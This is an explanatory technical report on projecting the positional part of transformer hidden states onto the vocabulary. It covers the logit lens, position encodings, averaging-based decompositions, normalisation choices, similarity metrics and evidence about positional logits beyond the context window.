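# Projecting the positional part of a transformer's hidden states onto the vocabulary

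## Hidden states, logits and the ways a model represents position

Projecting the positional part of a hidden state onto the vocabulary is an interpretability technique, a way to study what happens inside neural networks. It applies to transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer keeps a long vector, called the hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. It updates that vector layer by layer and converts the final version into a score for every token that could come next. Much of a hidden state depends on the text, but some of it may depend only on the token's position in the input. The technique passes just this positional part through the model's output step to find out which next tokens position alone makes more or less likely.

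### From token to prediction

This report covers decoder-only transformers, in which a causal mask lets each token draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). The model first looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first hidden state.

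Each layer then adds two things to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for position $t$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + f_t^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block and $f$ the output of the feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. From the hidden states it computes a query $q_t$ for the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every token $j$ up to and including the current one. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each pair. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which yields weights that sum to one, and the block's output is built from the weighted sum of the values.

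Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with two additions each, so its final hidden state is the starting vector plus 96 added vectors. Interpretability researchers often call this running sum the residual stream.

Two operations turn the final hidden state $h_t^L$ into a prediction. The final normalisation (LayerNorm, or the simpler RMSNorm) rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, then multiplies the result. In the notation of *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026):

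$$\text{logits}_t = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^L), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(\text{logits}_t)$$

A logit is the raw score of one vocabulary token, and softmax converts the full set of logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. These differences determine the odds between tokens. If one token's logit rises by 0.69 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first against the second double.

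### The logit lens

Since every layer adds to the same running sum, an investigator can apply the output step early and look at what comes out. That is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post. For a hidden state $h$ from any layer,

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

On GPT-2 the output mostly made sense. Early layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes crude guesses of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network the eventual top token usually ranked high, and later layers refined the order. There were exceptions, such as a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", where the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

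It's not obvious that the lens should work, because a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. *interpreting GPT* attributes the lens's success to additive updates, which make it easy for training to keep one coordinate system throughout, and to weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

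The formula accepts any vector of the right length, and researchers have used that freedom widely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define the projection for a generic vector $z$, leaving out the normalisation, and list applications to the outputs of single attention heads and to the output weights of single neurons. Some neurons turn out to promote a family of related words such as "press", "news" and "media". *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) applies the lens to an average of several hidden states. The positional part of a hidden state is one more vector of the same length, and the multiplication by $W_U$ is linear, so

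$$W_U(p + c) = W_U\,p + W_U\,c$$

for a positional part $p$ and a textual part $c$. Were it not for the normalisation, whose rescaling depends on the whole vector, the logits would split exactly into a share from position and a share from the text. The original post did not attempt any such split; a footnote says that it ignores GPT-2's positional embeddings.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens biased toward some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. This matters less for the final hidden state, which $W_U$ was trained to decode. A more serious problem for position is that a hidden state can hold information that the output step does not use. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, small trained classifiers (probes) recovered a count from the hidden states almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, yet the model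 still output the wrong number. Position could likewise be easy for a probe to recover from the final hidden state but have almost no effect on the logits. Rai and colleagues also warn that the lens yields correlational explanations, not causal ones, so a high score for a token does not establish that the vector caused the model to predict it.

### How position enters

Without a mask or some added signal, attention does not depend on token order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Designers mostly solve this by supplying position explicitly, but only some of their methods put positional information into the hidden state.

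The oldest way to represent position is to add a vector $p_t$ for position $t$ to the token's embedding before the first layer. In the original transformer these vectors were fixed patterns of sines and cosines, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned theirs during training. The hidden states of such a model therefore have a positional part from the start.

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, leaves the embedding alone. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotating each query and each key by an angle that grows with its position. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, then

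$$(R_t q_t)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_t^\top R_{j-t}\, k_j$$

and the score depends on the two vectors and the distance between them, whatever their absolute positions. ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, is cruder. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty of $m$ times the distance from each attention score, where $m$ is a fixed slope that differs between heads. At a slope of ½, a token ten places back loses 5 points before the softmax, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 150.

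Neither method changes the values, which are what attention passes on. Press and colleagues point out that the layer outputs therefore contain no *explicit* position information, though a model can still acquire this information without being given it.

The clearest demonstration comes from models with no position encoding, now usually called NoPE models. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in their position encoding. The NoPE model reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned embeddings and 12.51 with ALiBi. They then trained probes to predict a token's absolute position from its hidden state. At the first layer, the probe for the NoPE model did no better than chance. Within four layers the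 model had become position-aware, and by the middle layer the probe did about as well as it did on the model with learned embeddings.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask is responsible, since a model can approximate a token's position by estimating how many tokens precede it. Their control experiment is consistent with this. It used models without a causal mask, which fill in blanks using context from both sides, and removing the positional encoding raised their perplexity from 4.06 with learned embeddings to 147.18.

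*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how the causal mask can give a model information about position. In an untrained network, causal attention is close to a running average. The first token averages over itself alone and the hundredth over a hundred tokens, so the variance of the result shrinks in inverse proportion to position. The non-linear steps that follow can turn this change in variance into a shift in the average hidden state.

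Researchers disagree about whether RoPE models build up a comparable positional part. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that they tend not to. In its small models, trained on a synthetic task about distances between words, a single first-layer attention head did nearly all the positional work. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) did extract positional vectors from a RoPE language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and removing them changed the model's attention patterns. The second result is stronger evidence here because it comes from a model trained on ordinary text.

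The newest models may represent less absolute position in their hidden states. Many current models are hybrids, in which some layers attend over the whole input and others attend only over a short stretch or use a mechanism that needs less compute. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes a move in the whole-input layers from RoPE to p-RoPE, which rotates only part of each vector, and most recently to NoPE. It also cites an earlier study which found that these NoPE layers do not represent absolute position. If that finding holds up, there would be little absolute position to project onto the vocabulary in such models.

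### Context window, perplexity and attention sinks

The context window is the longest input on which developers trained a model. Positions beyond it are out of distribution: the model never met them in training. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model copes there. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

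and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

How far a model can process text beyond its window depends heavily on the position encoding. Learned embeddings have no vector for a position beyond the window, so models that use them can't process longer text at all. Press and colleagues trained models on 512-token inputs and tested them on longer ones. With sine-and-cosine embeddings, perplexity improved for the first 20 extra tokens and began to worsen after 50. With RoPE, it improved for up to 200 extra tokens. ALiBi did best at about twice the training length and remained strong at 10,000 tokens. However, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) later reported that models with ALiBi break down on text vastly longer than their training inputs.

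The same paper introduced the term "attention sink" for an early token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and every later position can attend to the first tokens. To test whether the position or the meaning of these tokens mattered, they ran the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on a long book while letting it attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158. It fell to 5.40 when the model could also attend to the first four tokens, and was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four, so their meaning hardly mattered.

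### Distortion or legitimate effect

Following *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), Dong and colleagues treat the final hidden state as the sum of a positional part and a part that depends on the text. They think that beyond the context window, the positional part can raise the logits of some vocabulary tokens and lower those of others regardless of the text, and that this damages the model's predictions.

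A shift in token probabilities due to position can be legitimate. Documents often open with titles, dates or greetings, and rarely with a closing bracket, so a model predicts better if it gives "Chapter" some extra probability at the very start of a book. A shift is a distortion when the statistics of text at that position do not support it, and it then makes predictions worse.

The size of the legitimate effect to expect depends on how developers split the training text. Llama 2's training data contained start markers, but according to Xiao and colleagues, developers added them before splitting the text into windows, which left a mostly random token in the first position. A window therefore seldom began at the start of a document. With data like that, the distribution of words after position 5 is about the same as after position 1,500, so training does little to produce an opening-words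 effect.

The average logits can differ between positions even without a positional bias, because a model makes sharper predictions when it has more context. Take a word that is correct a tenth of the time. Early in the window, with little context, a good model gives it a probability of 0.10 every time. Later, the model might give it 0.19 in half of all texts and 0.01 in the other half. The average probability is still 0.10, but the average log-probability has dropped from −2.30 to −3.13. A projection of the average hidden state tracks averages of logits, not of probabilities, so in a comparison of early and late positions this drop could look like a bias against the word.

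Legitimate explanations for a change in the scores are harder to find past the context window. Prose at token 3,000 reads much like prose at token 2,000, and a model trained on windows of 2,048 tokens could not have learned any difference between them. An abrupt change in the scores at that boundary would be good grounds for suspecting a distortion. Showing that the change does harm also requires measuring whether correcting the positional part improves predictions.

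## How the positional part is isolated and projected onto the vocabulary

The positional part of a hidden state is whatever the hidden states at one position have in common across texts. It can't be isolated from a single run of the model, because the hidden states also depend on the particular text in the input. The standard solution is to average over many texts. For example, averaging the hidden states at position 500 over thousands of unrelated texts cancels most of the differences between the texts and leaves what they share at that position. Multiplying that average by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the positional logits, one score per vocabulary token.

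A careful version of the method has six steps:

1. Collect several thousand unrelated texts and cut a window of the same length from each. Start each window at a random point in its document, so that titles and greetings do not pile up at the first positions.
2. Run the model on every window and save the final hidden state at each position.
3. Apply the final normalisation to each saved state separately.
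4. At each position, average the normalised states over the texts.
5. Subtract the average row of $W_U$ from every row, then multiply each averaged state by the result.
6. Compare positions by the distance between their logits and by the KL divergence between their softmax probabilities. Make the same comparison between two random halves of the texts at one position, to find out how large a difference chance produces.

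Dong and colleagues used a shorter procedure. They averaged the final hidden states, fed the averages into the output projection and measured how similar the resulting logits were at different positions. They do not mention the final normalisation when they describe this step.

### Two ways to write the split

The averaging comes from *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, in which Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong write the hidden state of text $c$ at position $t$ as a sum of four vectors:

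$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

For $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the first three are averages:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The residual is what remains of a hidden state after subtracting the overall mean, the position effect and the text effect. This decomposition has the same form as a two-way analysis of variance, with position and text as the two factors.

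A small example with single numbers in place of vectors illustrates the terms. Suppose text A has the states 5 and 9 at positions 1 and 2, and text B has the state 1 at both. The overall mean is 4. The position averages are 3 and 5, so $\mathrm{pos}$ is −1 at position 1 and +1 at position 2. The text averages are 7 and 1, so $\mathrm{ctx}$ is +3 for A and −3 for B. The residuals are −1 and +1 for A, and +1 and −1 for B. Between the two positions, A's state rises by 4 and B's does not change, but the positional term rises by 2 because it is an average over texts and need not match any one of them. Differences in how position affects each text go into the residual, which Song and Zhong found was not negligible and left for later work.

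Dong and colleagues use a simpler split. For $N$ texts and a context window of $T$ positions,

$$p_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} h_{s,t}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad m_t = p_t - u, \qquad c_{s,t} = h_{s,t} - p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the positional vector, $u$ the mean vector, $m_t$ the positional basis and $c_{s,t}$ the context component. The two schemes agree on the same data, with $u$ equal to $\mu$, $m_t$ equal to $\mathrm{pos}_t$, and $c_{s,t}$ equal to $\mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$. Dong and colleagues also apply the split to positions past the context window. They still subtract the average from inside the window, so $m_t$ measures how far a position has moved from the states the model produced in training.

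Song and Zhong used about 6,400 sequences, most of them 512 tokens long. They kept that length even for Llama 2, whose context window is eight times longer, because their computing power was limited. Dong and colleagues used 32,000 samples from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, on models with a window of 2,048 tokens. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. If a token's logit varies between texts with a standard deviation of 3, its average has a standard error of about 0.04 over 6,400 independent texts and less than 0.02 over 32,000. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the largest error can be more than four times the standard error, so a ranking of the tokens whose logits position raises most will always contain some flukes unless the real effects are well above the largest errors.

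The first position needs separate treatment. Song and Zhong dropped it because it is an attention sink and distorts the measurements. If the model puts a start marker there, every text also has the same token at position 1, so the average at that position includes everything the model computes about the marker as well as any information about position.

An investigator can project either the positional vector or the positional basis. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment,

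$$W_U\,p_t = W_U\,u + W_U\,m_t$$

The term $W_U u$ is the same at every position and includes the model's general preference for common words. Projecting $p_t$ therefore shows what the model tends to predict at position $t$, and projecting $m_t$ shows how that tendency differs from the average across positions. The difference in logits between two positions is the same whether $p_t$ or $m_t$ is projected.

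The shared term $W_U u$ affects similarity scores. Cosine similarity, the usual choice, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a large shared term pulls all the cosines towards 1. The positional basis vectors sum to zero over the window, so they can't all point in similar directions. Logits that are nearly identical at all positions in the window are therefore possible only with the positional vectors, which Dong and colleagues projected.

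### The geometry of the positional basis

Song and Zhong found that the positional basis has few dimensions in several trained models. Averaged over layers, they estimate about 11 for GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions in the version they used, and about 9 for Llama 2, whose hidden states have 4,096. Multiplying by $W_U$ cannot add dimensions, so if the final layer is similar, about a dozen patterns of raised and lowered tokens are enough to describe most of position's effect on the logits inside the window. An investigator could then inspect those patterns instead of reading thousands of separate lists.

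The basis is also smooth. On a plot of its two main directions, successive positions trace a continuous curve, often a spiral. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies, which capture slow variation, account for more than 99% of the pattern of similarities between positions. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only to add numbers, those frequencies account for about 50%, and the basis is much more jagged. In language models, positions 700 and 701 should therefore have almost the same positional logits, and a sudden jump between neighbours would need explaining.

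Song and Zhong found a similar low-dimensional, spiral structure when they ran the models on unfamiliar material, using computer code for GPT-2 and random tokens for the multilingual model BLOOM. Random tokens have no openings, topics or endings, so the structure in BLOOM can't depend on what writers usually put at a given point in a document.

The third property is that the positional vectors $\mathrm{pos}_t$ are nearly orthogonal to the context vectors $\mathrm{ctx}_c$. Song and Zhong's measure of overlap is 0.05 for GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, against about 0.1 for random vectors. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2, whose overlap is 0.19 on the same text and 0.32 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Even perfect orthogonality in the hidden state would not separate position from context in the logits, because $W_U$ does not preserve angles. If the positional part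 is $(1, 0)$, the context component is $(0, 1)$ and a token's row in $W_U$ is $(1, 1)$, both parts raise that token's logit by 1.

Song and Zhong also measured how large the positional basis is relative to the hidden states after subtracting the global mean. On OpenWebText, the ratio averaged over layers was 0.84 for GPT-2, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2. This order is consistent with how the models represent position, since GPT-2 adds position vectors to its embeddings, while BLOOM uses ALiBi and Llama 2 uses RoPE. But the models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from three models what causes the difference.

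The ratio of 0.84 compares operator norms, which measure how much each set of vectors varies along its single strongest direction, so it doesn't mean that 84% of the hidden state is positional. Suppose position contributes a variance of 10 along one direction, and text contributes a variance of 1 along each of 700 directions, including that one. The ratio is then about 0.95, although position supplies only 1.4% of the total variance. The 0.84 is also an average over layers, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's ratio collapses in its last layers, where the vocabulary projection takes place.

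A few "rogue dimensions", coordinates with very large means and variances, can dominate both the ratio and the cosines. To prevent this, *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which splits hidden states into grammatical components by a similar averaging method, first divides every coordinate by its standard deviation. This rescaling is sensible for measuring geometry but would be wrong for the vocabulary projection, because $W_U$ was trained on the unscaled coordinates.

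### Which scale to use for a part

The final normalisation stands between the hidden state and $W_U$. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar{h}}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the vector's coordinates, $\sigma(h)$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that multiply and shift each coordinate. RMSNorm leaves out $\bar{h}$ and $\beta$ and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, or RMS. Subtracting the average, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ cause no difficulty for a split into parts. The division does, because $\sigma(h)$ depends on the whole state.

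The positional part can be divided by its own scale, as if it were a complete hidden state, or by the scale of the full state it came from, which is called freezing the scale. Suppose RMSNorm has $\gamma$ equal to 1, and the hidden state $(3, 4)$ is the sum of a positional part $(0, 1)$ and a context component $(3, 3)$. The RMS of the full state is 3.54, so the model passes $(0.85, 1.13)$ to $W_U$. With the frozen scale, the parts become $(0, 0.28)$ and $(0.85, 0.85)$, which add up to the same vector. With their own scales, they become $(0, 1.41)$ and $(1, 1)$, which add up to $(1, 2.41)$, and the positional part is five times as large as with the frozen scale.

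Normalizing the positional part by its own scale inflates it more the smaller it is. Under RMSNorm, a copy of the part a thousand times smaller would have the same projection as the original. The projection can therefore show which tokens position favours, but not whether the preference is strong enough to matter.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, use the frozen scale to trace parts of a hidden state through a whole network, precisely because the parts then sum to the original. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for the gap between two tokens' logits. Adapted to a positional part $p$ and a context component $c$ under RMSNorm, it reads

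$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \frac{w^\top p + w^\top c}{\mathrm{rms}(p + c)}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (W_U[y] - W_U[y'])$$

where $W_U[y]$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $y$. The split is exact, and because it concerns a difference between logits, no arbitrary constant enters.

Even when the parts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, a part's contribution doesn't equal the effect of removing it. Deleting the positional part changes the scale by which the model divides the remainder, which changes every other contribution too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this difference for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's contribution to the correct token's logit, computed with the original scale, with the change in that logit after subtracting the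 head's output and normalising again. The two differed, on average, by 49% of the typical size of the true change.

Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's variable division, and the discrepancy fell to zero. Predictions became slightly worse, with a loss about 0.03 higher for the largest model. These models would be well suited to the positional projection because they don't require choosing a scale. Baroni and colleagues tested only attention heads, so the discrepancy for positional parts could be larger or smaller than 49%.

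*READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, identifies the clearest failure of the frozen scale. If a part points in the same direction as the full state and has a tenth of its length, it accounts for a tenth of every logit under the frozen scale. Yet removing it leaves the logits unchanged, because RMSNorm rescales the remainder to the standard size. This problem may well affect measurements of the positional part, because the length of hidden states can vary with position. Baroni and colleagues note that GPT-2's hidden states have consistently higher variance at the first token than elsewhere. To find out what a positional part does, an investigator should therefore subtract it, normalise again and measure the change in the logits.

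Averaging is more complicated because each text has its own scale. Suppose two texts have states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ at some position. RMSNorm turns them into $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, and their average, $(0.71, 0.71)$, gives both texts equal weight. Averaging before normalising gives $(0.5, 5)$, which RMSNorm turns into $(0.14, 1.41)$, so the second text counts ten times as much only because its state was longer. Normalising each state first avoids this. It amounts to using each text's own frozen scale, and it gives the result an exact meaning.

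### What the softmax of the positional logits means

Let $z_s$ be the logits that the model outputs for text $s$ at position $t$, and $q_s$ the corresponding probabilities. For every token $v$,

$$\log q_s(v) = z_s(v) - \log Z_s$$

where $Z_s$ is the total by which softmax divides. Since $W_U$ is linear, projecting the average of the normalised states gives exactly the average of the logits:

$$\bar{z}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s z_s(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \log q_s(v) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \log Z_s$$

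The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears in the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\bar{z})(v) = \frac{\prod_s q_s(v)^{1/N}}{\sum_{w}\prod_s q_s(w)^{1/N}}$$

This is the normalised geometric mean of the model's predictions at that position. For each token, it multiplies the $N$ probabilities together and takes the $N$th root, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) uses the same identity to approximate an ordinary average of predictions.

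The approximation can be poor because the geometric mean gives confident predictions more weight than the ordinary average does. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model predicts $(0.99, 0.01)$ in one text and $(0.5, 0.5)$ in another. The ordinary average is $(0.745, 0.255)$, while the normalized geometric mean is about $(0.91, 0.09)$. The odds in the two texts are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is $\sqrt{99}$, or about 10 to 1.

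Only the ordinary average is directly comparable with how often tokens occur, so a gap between the geometric mean and a token's actual frequency need not be a bias. The geometric mean is also sensitive to single texts. If a token has a probability of 0.1 in 99 texts and one in a trillion in the hundredth, its geometric mean before rescaling is 22% lower than if the probability were 0.1 in all 100, while its ordinary average is only 1% lower.

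Projecting the positional basis instead gives each token a log-ratio score that compares its geometric mean probability at position $t$ with that over the whole window. Rare tokens can therefore top the list even if the model still almost never outputs them. For example, a token gains 4.6 logits when its typical probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a million.

The formula is no longer exact if the raw states are averaged before normalising. States from different texts point in different directions, so their average is shorter than they are, and normalisation stretches it back to full length. If all the states have the same length and their average is half as long, the stretching doubles every logit difference, apart from any fixed bias, and odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The resulting distribution is more sharply peaked than the model's geometric-mean prediction.

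The derivation also shows that, with normalised states, averaging the model's output logits at position $t$ gives the same positional logits without splitting any hidden state. The split saves storage, because a hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, but it adds no information about causes. Anything that shifts the model's average output at a position will also shift the positional logits.

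By definition, the context components average to zero at each position, so any change that the texts share counts as positional, whatever produced it. Suppose that past the context window, attention stops retrieving the relevant earlier words, and the model falls back on guessing "the" and "of" everywhere. The positional logits would change a great deal, and a reader could mistake this retrieval failure for the positional part of the final hidden state pushing up "the" and "of". The average logits can also miss a real effect of position. If a distant position made the model overrate a token in half of all texts and underrate it by the same number of logits in the other half, its predictions would suffer but the average logits would stay the same.

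### Comparing two positions

Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare logits because it can be close to 1 even when the odds between tokens are very different. Suppose three tokens have the logits $(8.5, 3.5, 0)$ at one position and $(7.5, 4.5, 0)$ at another. The cosine similarity is 0.99, but the odds of the first token over the second are 148 to 1 at the first position and 20 to 1 at the second, a factor of 7.4.

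The cosine between two logit vectors can also be below 1 when their probabilities are identical. Subtracting 4 from every logit at the second position gives $(3.5, 0.5, -4)$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the cosine between the original and shifted vectors is only 0.61.

With a real vocabulary, two positions' logits can have a cosine similarity near 1 even when the odds of some tokens differ greatly, because the logits share a large component. Suppose the shared component has length 1,000, and the second position also raises the logits of four tokens by 5 each, at right angles to the shared component. The cosine similarity is then 0.99995, although the odds of those four tokens against all others are 148 times higher at the second position.

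Centring subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from each token's logit, which removes the arbitrary constant shared by all the logits. A centred logit is the logarithm of the token's probability relative to the geometric mean of all the probabilities in that distribution. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) derives this for attention weights, and the same algebra applies to tokens. Subtracting the average row of $W_U$ from every row, as in step 5, centres the logits.

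Centring alone isn't enough, because the two centred vectors in the first example, $(4.5, -0.5, -4)$ and $(3.5, 0.5, -4)$, still have a cosine of 0.98. The distance between them, 1.41, is more informative. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distance is a proper metric between distributions. Statisticians who study proportions call it the Aitchison distance.

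It has one drawback, which is that it counts every token equally. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are implausible at any given point, and small changes among them can swamp a change in the few that the model might actually output. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights tokens by probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{r(v)}$$

The divergence equals the extra loss from predicting with $r$ when tokens follow $q$. In the example, the divergence of the second position from the first is only 0.029 nats, because the first token remains by far the most likely and the second token's probability rises only from 0.7% to 4.7%.

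Conversely, Nielsen and colleagues point out that large changes among tokens with almost no probability barely affect KL divergence. They prove that the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence. The KL divergence gives an upper bound on the squared distance only if no probability falls below some floor, and that bound is very loose. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it allows the squared distance to be more than 23 million times the KL divergence, even with the highest possible floor.

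It makes sense to use both logit distance and KL divergence. If the logit distance is large but the KL divergence is tiny, position reorders tokens the model was not going to output anyway. If both are large, the average prediction has changed in a way that can affect the next token. In that case, listing the tokens that contribute most to the KL sum is more useful than listing those with the largest change in logit.

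### Projecting from earlier layers

Everything so far applies to the final hidden state. An investigator can also average hidden states at an earlier layer and apply the logit lens to the result, perhaps to find out where a positional preference arises. The meaning of the scores is much less clear there. Because every layer adds to the running sum, the positional vector at the final layer $L$ is

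$$p_t^L = p_t^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \bar{F}_t^k$$

where $\bar{F}_t^k$ is the average update that layer $k$ makes at position $t$. Projecting $p_t^l$ leaves out all the later updates, which can differ between positions. A preference visible at layer 5 may be cancelled by layer 10, and one that appears at layer 10 may be invisible at layer 5.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) measured the logit lens's error on ordinary hidden states by comparing its average probabilities with those of the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was off by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family, differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token.

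Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training adjusts both so that the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that after the first layer of a 12-layer model, the top token was correct 3.0% of the time with the logit lens and 9.0% with the tuned lens. After the last layer, both reached 39.0%.

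For positional vectors, the tuned lens is only a partial fix. It uses the same $A_l$ and $b_l$ at every position, so it cannot correct separately for updates that later layers make at particular positions. A lens trained inside the context window may also fail beyond it, where the states differ from those it was trained on.

Strange tokens at the top of an early-layer projection are, on their own, weak evidence of a positional effect. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens's top predictions at early layers come mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. This is probably because most of the vocabulary lies outside that group. If an average state at layer 3 seems to promote obscure word fragments at position 2,500, an investigator should check whether it does the same at position 500 before attributing this to position.

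A vector's projection can also look meaningless even when the vector strongly affects the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors, which are built much like the positional basis. Each is the average hidden state from prompts with worked examples of a task, such as forming plurals, minus the average from prompts without examples. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task. Across 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, some of these vectors steered the model correctly more than 90% of the time, yet their vocabulary projections were incoherent, with top tokens such as "deo" and "aber". On average, correct answers made up no more than 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

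Nadaf found a particularly wide gap when the task was naming a country's capital. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right answer 88% of the time. Applied to the model's hidden states without the added vector, the logit lens placed the right answer among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them, closed only one of 14 such gaps. A small neural network trained as a decoder recovered the answer in five of ten cases.

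The likely explanation is that an early vector can change what later layers compute without directly promoting any particular token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three sources of error in projecting directly from an earlier layer: the final rescaling, later attention heads that amplify or cancel the signal, and later feed-forward blocks that transform it. At the final layer, only the rescaling remains. All three can distort projections of early positional vectors, and since these vectors are known to shape attention, they could quite plausibly affect the predictions through later layers. An incoherent projection from layer 4 is therefore not evidence that position has no effect on the predictions. Testing for an effect requires changing the positional part at that layer, running the rest of the model and comparing the final logits.

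## What the projection shows inside and beyond the context window

Direct evidence about positional logits inside and beyond the context window comes from one paper by Dong and colleagues, posted in May 2024 and published at NeurIPS later that year. They studied why models fail on text longer than their window. In the model they examined most closely, the positional logits were nearly the same at all positions inside the window but different beyond it. They concluded that unfamiliar positional vectors damage the model's predictions. The change they measured appears in several models, but we can't establish its cause from the projection.

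### The main experiment

Dong and colleagues removed RoPE from TinyLlama, an open language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained the model on another 50 billion tokens with a window of 2,048 tokens, so that it learned to work without any position encoding. They call the result TL-NoPE. Past the window, both the rotations and the positional vectors in a RoPE model are unfamiliar, and either could make it fail. TL-NoPE has no rotations, so they can't be the reason if it fails past its window.

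Researchers multiplied the last layer's positional vectors by the output matrix and compared the resulting logits for every pair of positions up to about 4,000. Their heat map has a sharp boundary at the edge of the context window. Positions inside the window have very similar logits to one another, while positions beyond it have different logits. The model also fails beyond the window. On PG-19, a collection of books, its perplexity rose from 11.92 with inputs of about 2,000 tokens to above 1,000 with inputs twice as long.

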